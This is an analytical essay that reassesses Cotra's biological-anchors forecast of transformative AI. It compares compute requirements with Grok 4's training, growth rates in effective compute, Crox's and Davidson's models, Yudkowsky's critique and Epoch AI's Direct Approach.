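Grok 4's training used about 500 times as much compute as Cotra's median estimate for a human lifetime, and about one 200-trillionth of her median estimate for evolution. But her estimates assume the methods of 2020, and xAI had better ones. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate used in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, each operation after five years would accomplish as much as 243 did in 2020. Grok 4's training would then be equivalent to about 1.2e29 FLOP with 2020 methods.

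The last column of this table shows when the largest training runs would reach each median if effective compute kept growing from mid-2025 at the rate reported in the same review, 10.7-fold a year.

| Hypothesis | Median with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Median ÷ 5e26 | Median ÷ 1.2e29 | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 20 | 0.08 | Already passed |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 20,000 | 80 | 2027 |
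| Genome | 3e33 | 6 million | 25,000 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 60 million | 250,000 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 2e11 | 8e8 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 2e14 | 8e11 | 2037 |

The later dates are probably too early. John Crox, who compared forecasts with Epoch AI's data in 2025, expected energy supply to become a serious obstacle at around 1e29 physical FLOP. The largest runs would reach that level in about 2029 on this trend. The conversion to 2020 terms also assumes that the measured efficiency gains would apply to a model far larger than any in the studies.

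The compute figures are themselves estimates. When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. A figure inferred this way is not independent evidence of how much ability a given amount of compute produces.

### Much smaller than the projected model

Cotra expected a transformative model to have about 3e14 parameters and to run at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. Developers of leading models rarely publish their sizes, but training compute allows a rough estimate. Training an ordinary Transformer takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment), and DeepMind recommended about 20 tokens per parameter in a 2022 study. By these figures, a training run of 5e26 FLOP would suit a model with about 2e12 parameters, roughly 1/150 of Cotra's projection.

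Running such a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. At roughly five tokens per subjective second, that is 2e13 FLOP, 500 times less than Cotra's figure and 50 times less than her central estimate for the brain. That is still within the low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain. A mixture-of-experts model could have more parameters and use the same compute per token.

Cotra's estimates depend heavily on model size. If a model of this size were enough for transformative AI, her formula would lower the short-horizon median from 1e31 to about 4e26 FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4's training used. The medium-horizon median would fall from 3e34 to about 1e30 FLOP.

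Developers have used much of the extra compute to train on more data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 2e12 parameters would train on 4e13 tokens. Cotra counted GPT-3's 300 billion tokens as about 100 lifetimes of experience, so 4e13 tokens would be about 13,000 lifetimes. She thought the lifetime hypothesis could be right if a small model learned from very frequent feedback, or if a large one learned as efficiently as a child. Current systems are much closer to the small model. However, they run somewhat above the 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second she had in mind, and their training uses far more compute than a brain does in a lifetime.

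### What the systems can do

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long people take to do the tasks that AI can do. In February 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cited METR's measurements. AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and a growing share of those that take hours, and were close to doing tasks that take a full day. By December, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. No system yet does the full range of human intellectual work.

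These abilities fit the short-horizon hypothesis better than many people would have guessed in 2020. Cotra thought that models trained with short horizons could automate more than 5% of paid work or make it much more efficient. Her examples included customer service, booking appointments, finding citations and writing routine code. At the time, the code-completion service TabNine used a version of GPT-2 trained on about two million files, and she judged such tools "a little bit useful". Several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the compute needed to train a transformative model. Next-token prediction has since proved a good foundation for much longer tasks.

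Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model may work for a long time before it gets a reward. If most of the remaining progress has to come from training on tasks that take hours, the average horizon could move into Cotra's medium range. The evidence therefore favours the short- and medium-horizon hypotheses but does not clearly favour one over the other.

Scott Alexander draws a different conclusion in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He rules out the short-horizon estimate because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and AGI has not arrived. But METR measures the length of the task, whereas Cotra's horizon is the time between training signals. A model that gets feedback at every token can learn a task that takes hours, so success at hour-long tasks does not disprove the short-horizon hypothesis. Alexander's other argument is more useful. He doubts AGI needs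 a horizon of years, because most human projects take less time or can be divided into parts that do.

The long-horizon and evolution hypotheses fit recent progress less well. If the evolution hypothesis is right, AI systems can already do day-long programming tasks with about a trillionth of the effective compute needed for a transformative model. That is possible if the missing abilities require vastly more compute than the ones AI has acquired. Cotra's main candidate for such an ability was learning new skills as quickly as people do, which success at programming does not directly test.

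The lack of AGI is also evidence against low estimates. Cotra ruled out requirements below 1e23 FLOP because developers had already used that much. The same reasoning now counts against requirements well below 1e29 FLOP in 2020 terms, including most of the range where the lifetime hypothesis seemed most likely.

### How far the growth forecast missed

Most published assessments of Cotra's report are about dates, which depend on both the compute requirement and how fast developers approach it. In 2023 Tom Davidson, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, extended her model to include AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Crox then compared the assumptions behind Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements and projections.

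According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year (matching the forecast for effective compute only by coincidence), and algorithmic efficiency grew threefold. If the forecast gain in efficiency was 1.3-fold, as Alexander says, the forecast for physical compute was about 2.8-fold. On these figures, algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude.

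Alexander estimates that training compute must grow by twelve orders of magnitude, which is roughly the gap between what GPT-3 used and Cotra's median requirement. The number of years this takes is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth factor.

| Assumption | Annual growth | Years to grow by a factor of 1e12 |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Correct physical compute only | 4.7-fold | 18 |
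| Correct algorithms only | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Correct both | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Starting in 2020, the original forecast reaches the target in about 2042 and the corrected one in about 2032. Cotra's model gave a later median, 2052, because it did not assume growth would stay at 3.6-fold. In Epoch AI's summary of her assumptions, spending on the largest run doubles every two years after 2025, the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, and efficiency doubles every two to three years. At the resulting growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year, twelve orders of magnitude take 31 years. Crox's comparison is similar, with about 12-fold actual growth against 2.5-fold in Davidson's model.

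Part of the error arose because neither forecaster accounted for longer training runs, which Epoch AI finds have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, because at some point a developer would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months and expects leading developers to reach it around 2027. If they did not compensate with more chips, growth in effective compute would fall from 10.7-fold to about 7-fold a year, and the twelve orders of magnitude would take about a year longer.

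Forethought also estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Both estimates treat better methods as a multiplier on compute, but the size of that multiplier is disputed. If efficiency for a fixed target grew only 1.57-fold a year, as Patel and Han measured in small models, total growth would be about 5.7-fold a year, and closing the same gap would take 16 years.

### Whether only one parameter failed

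Alexander thinks progress since 2020 supports most of Cotra's framework. That progress has come largely from building bigger data centres, and he finds that better methods have acted much like a multiplier on compute. Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but he thinks her error on algorithmic progress was enough to make the forecast wrong. He attributes the error to her reliance on the ImageNet study, which measured progress in matching AlexNet. That task had become easy, and later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

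She assumed slower progress than that study found, but this explains only part of the error. A halving every 16 months is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Combined with her forecast for physical compute, that rate would still take 18 years to produce the twelve orders of magnitude.

Alexander also says that Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got AGI in 2030. But besides raising the growth rates, Crox cut the compute requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude, from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP with 2022 methods. The faster growth alone moved the model's date from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028 in the central scenario and a mean of 2030 across Crox's scenarios.

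The lower requirement came from a judgement about what AI could already do. Crox guessed that the best systems of late 2024, at about 1e27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% would take about six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP. Applying that assumption to the late-2024 systems gives a requirement of 2e32. Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with data, and considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable.

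This weakens the claim that a single parameter failed. Capable systems may have appeared earlier than Cotra forecast because progress towards a roughly correct requirement was unexpectedly fast, or because the requirement was several orders of magnitude too high. Although growth in compute is measurable, nobody can measure the remaining distance to AGI until somebody builds it. Alexander's evidence on that distance is that Cotra's estimates match how far away AGI subjectively seems, the kind of impression she had hoped not to rely on.

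The compute requirement will be easier to judge if AGI arrives. On the trend in the first table, arrival in 2027 would suggest a requirement near 1e31 FLOP in 2020 terms, at the short-horizon median, and arrival at the end of 2030 about 3e34 FLOP, Cotra's overall median. Either figure would be only an upper limit on the minimum compute needed.

Cotra's forecast was also too confident about the speed of progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, pointed out in 2022 that her model used single values for the halving times of compute prices and algorithmic requirements. It should have used probability distributions, which would have widened the range of dates. According to Epoch AI's summary, the model gives only about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030.

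### The prediction about GPT-4

In his 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky also guessed that scaling the GPT architecture would bring little more after around "GPT-4", which we can now check. This guess was his main reason for doubting that a very large network of the kind Cotra described would work.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, trained with roughly 2e25 to 3e25 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 20 times as much, and the models that followed GPT-4 were far more capable. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the relations between scale and performance have mostly held. Alexander finds one clear break in trend since Cotra's report. The length of the tasks that models could do started to rise faster in about 2024, when developers began training them to reason at length before answering.

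The prediction of saturation near GPT-4 was wrong for the architecture, but it remains uncertain how far text prediction alone could have gone. Reasoning models start as large networks that predict text, and better starting models have made reinforcement learning more effective. But reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, so their success is only a partial test of a larger GPT. A defender of Yudkowsky could say that this new training method rescued an approach that was reaching its limits. In December 2022, he had predicted only that scaling up ChatGPT would not by itself produce AGI, and nobody has shown that it would.

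This counts against Yudkowsky's reason for rejecting Cotra's upper limit, but it does not establish the limit, because the largest known training run still used far less compute than her median estimate.

### Yudkowsky's verdict on his own critique

In the 2025 discussion he started about Open Philanthropy's past beliefs, Yudkowsky called his critique of Cotra's report "clearly correct in retrospect". He also thought the report's errors had been obvious when it came out. He blamed Open Philanthropy, which sponsored and cited the report, more than Cotra.

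Daniel Kokotajlo replied that he had built directly on her model. He went through the spreadsheet, changed the parameters he disagreed with, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a sign of the problem. He asked why, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, people didn't just admit that they start with an intuition and then look for parameters that fit it. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. He agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe, but said a model can still help them state and refine those beliefs.

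A commenter on Alexander's review raised a similar suspicion, that social pressure had largely settled Cotra's conclusion in advance. The commenter suggested that if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have changed something else to keep a respectable date, and noted that when she shortened her timelines in 2022, to a median of about 2040, she gave around five reasons, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. Alexander thought the suspicion was unlikely to be right, because the ImageNet study was almost the only one available and Cotra's other inputs had held up well. Still, the 2022 revision shows that a reasonable person could have got earlier dates from the model in several ways.

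Cotra's defenders compared her with other forecasters of the time. One participant in the 2025 discussion recalled that her report had projected billion-dollar training runs by 2025. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $100 million in 2030. Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate of $400 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. Cotra was much closer, but she based that forecast on trends in spending and hardware, so its success doesn't test the biological estimates.

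The accuracy of the forecast's dates is not enough to judge whether the biological estimates were useful. Even with perfect biological estimates, the forecast could be late because it got the rate of algorithmic progress wrong. A good forecast of spending could also make it look successful when the biological estimates were useless.

### Estimates that use less biology

Removing most of the biological assumptions is one way to judge how much they contribute. Spreading probability evenly across orders of magnitude from 1e23 to 1e41 FLOP requires no assumptions about brain size or horizon length, and gives a median of 1e32. Keeping Cotra's 10% probability for requirements above the range raises the median to 1e33. An even spread that starts at 1e23 and is as wide as Cotra's distribution, about 22 orders of magnitude, has a median of 1e34.

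| Method | Median (FLOP) | What biology contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's weighted hypotheses | 3e34 | Brain speed, genome, lifetime, evolution |
| Even spread, 1e23 to 1e41 | 1e32 | The upper end |
| The same, with 10% above 1e41 | 1e33 | The upper end |
| Even spread over 22 orders of magnitude | 1e34 | The width |
| Crox, from the abilities of 2024 systems | About 2e33 | A small part of the assumed gap |

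Crox's figure is higher here than the 2e32 given earlier because the table converts it from 2022 methods to 2020 methods, using a factor of three per year. The figure has some basis in biology, since Davidson considered how animals' behaviour changes with brain size when he estimated the gap between partial and full automation.

All these medians are within about 2.5 orders of magnitude of Cotra's. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would cover that gap in less than two and a half years. Alexander similarly finds that keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis in Cotra's model hardly changes the forecast, because the high and low hypotheses roughly cancel out. He concedes that this may have been good luck.

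The agreement is partly built in, because the first even spread takes its upper end from evolution and the last takes its width from Cotra's own distribution. With an upper end of 1e35, the even spread would have a median of 1e29. Biology therefore matters mainly for suggesting how far up the range should go, while the detailed estimates of brain speed and horizon length move the middle by a few orders of magnitude.

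An even spread across the orders of magnitude from 1e23 to 1e41 FLOP gives about a 34% chance that 1.2e29 FLOP would be enough for AGI. Cotra's weights probably give less than 15%, since the lifetime hypothesis has only 5% of the weight and most of the short-horizon hypothesis lies above 1.2e29 FLOP. If developers have in effect reached that level without producing AGI, her distribution has done slightly better so far. This is weak evidence, because the even spread also gave that outcome about a 66% chance.

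Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* (2023) bases its compute estimate on how well a model imitates human text instead of on the brain. A language model's excess loss, the part that better training could remove, measures how far its predictions are from the true pattern of human text. It also equals the rate, per token, at which an ideal judge reading the model's writing gains evidence that the writing is artificial. If the excess loss is so small that a judge cannot tell the model's scientific papers from human ones, the model should be able to do the intellectual work of writing them. The compute needed to reach that loss is an upper limit, since a system might do the work well without writing exactly as people do.

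The results of DeepMind's 2022 study imply this relation for efficiently trained models:

**Excess loss = 1,070 × C^−0.154**

For example, suppose the text is 20,000 tokens long and the judge needs odds of nine to one to reach a verdict. An ideal judge reaches one when the accumulated excess is 2.2, the natural logarithm of nine. To prevent a verdict before the end of the text, the model's excess must be no more than 0.00011 per token, which takes about 2e45 FLOP. But people need more text than an ideal judge to notice the same difference. If they need 50 times as much, an excess of 0.0055 per token is low enough, and the requirement falls to about 2e34 FLOP.

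That estimate is very close to Cotra's median only because of the assumption about the judge. If people need ten times as much text as an ideal judge, the requirement is about 8e38 FLOP, and if they need 500 times as much, it is 7e27 FLOP. Changing the judge's skill by a factor of ten changes the requirement by about 6.5 orders of magnitude, while changing Cotra's estimate of brain speed by the same factor changes her estimate of the requirement by less than two.

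The test is also much stricter than the work requires. By this relation, a model trained with 5e26 FLOP could write only about 1,300 tokens before a judge who needs 50 times as much text as an ideal judge could identify it. Systems trained with about that much compute can already do programming tasks that take people hours.
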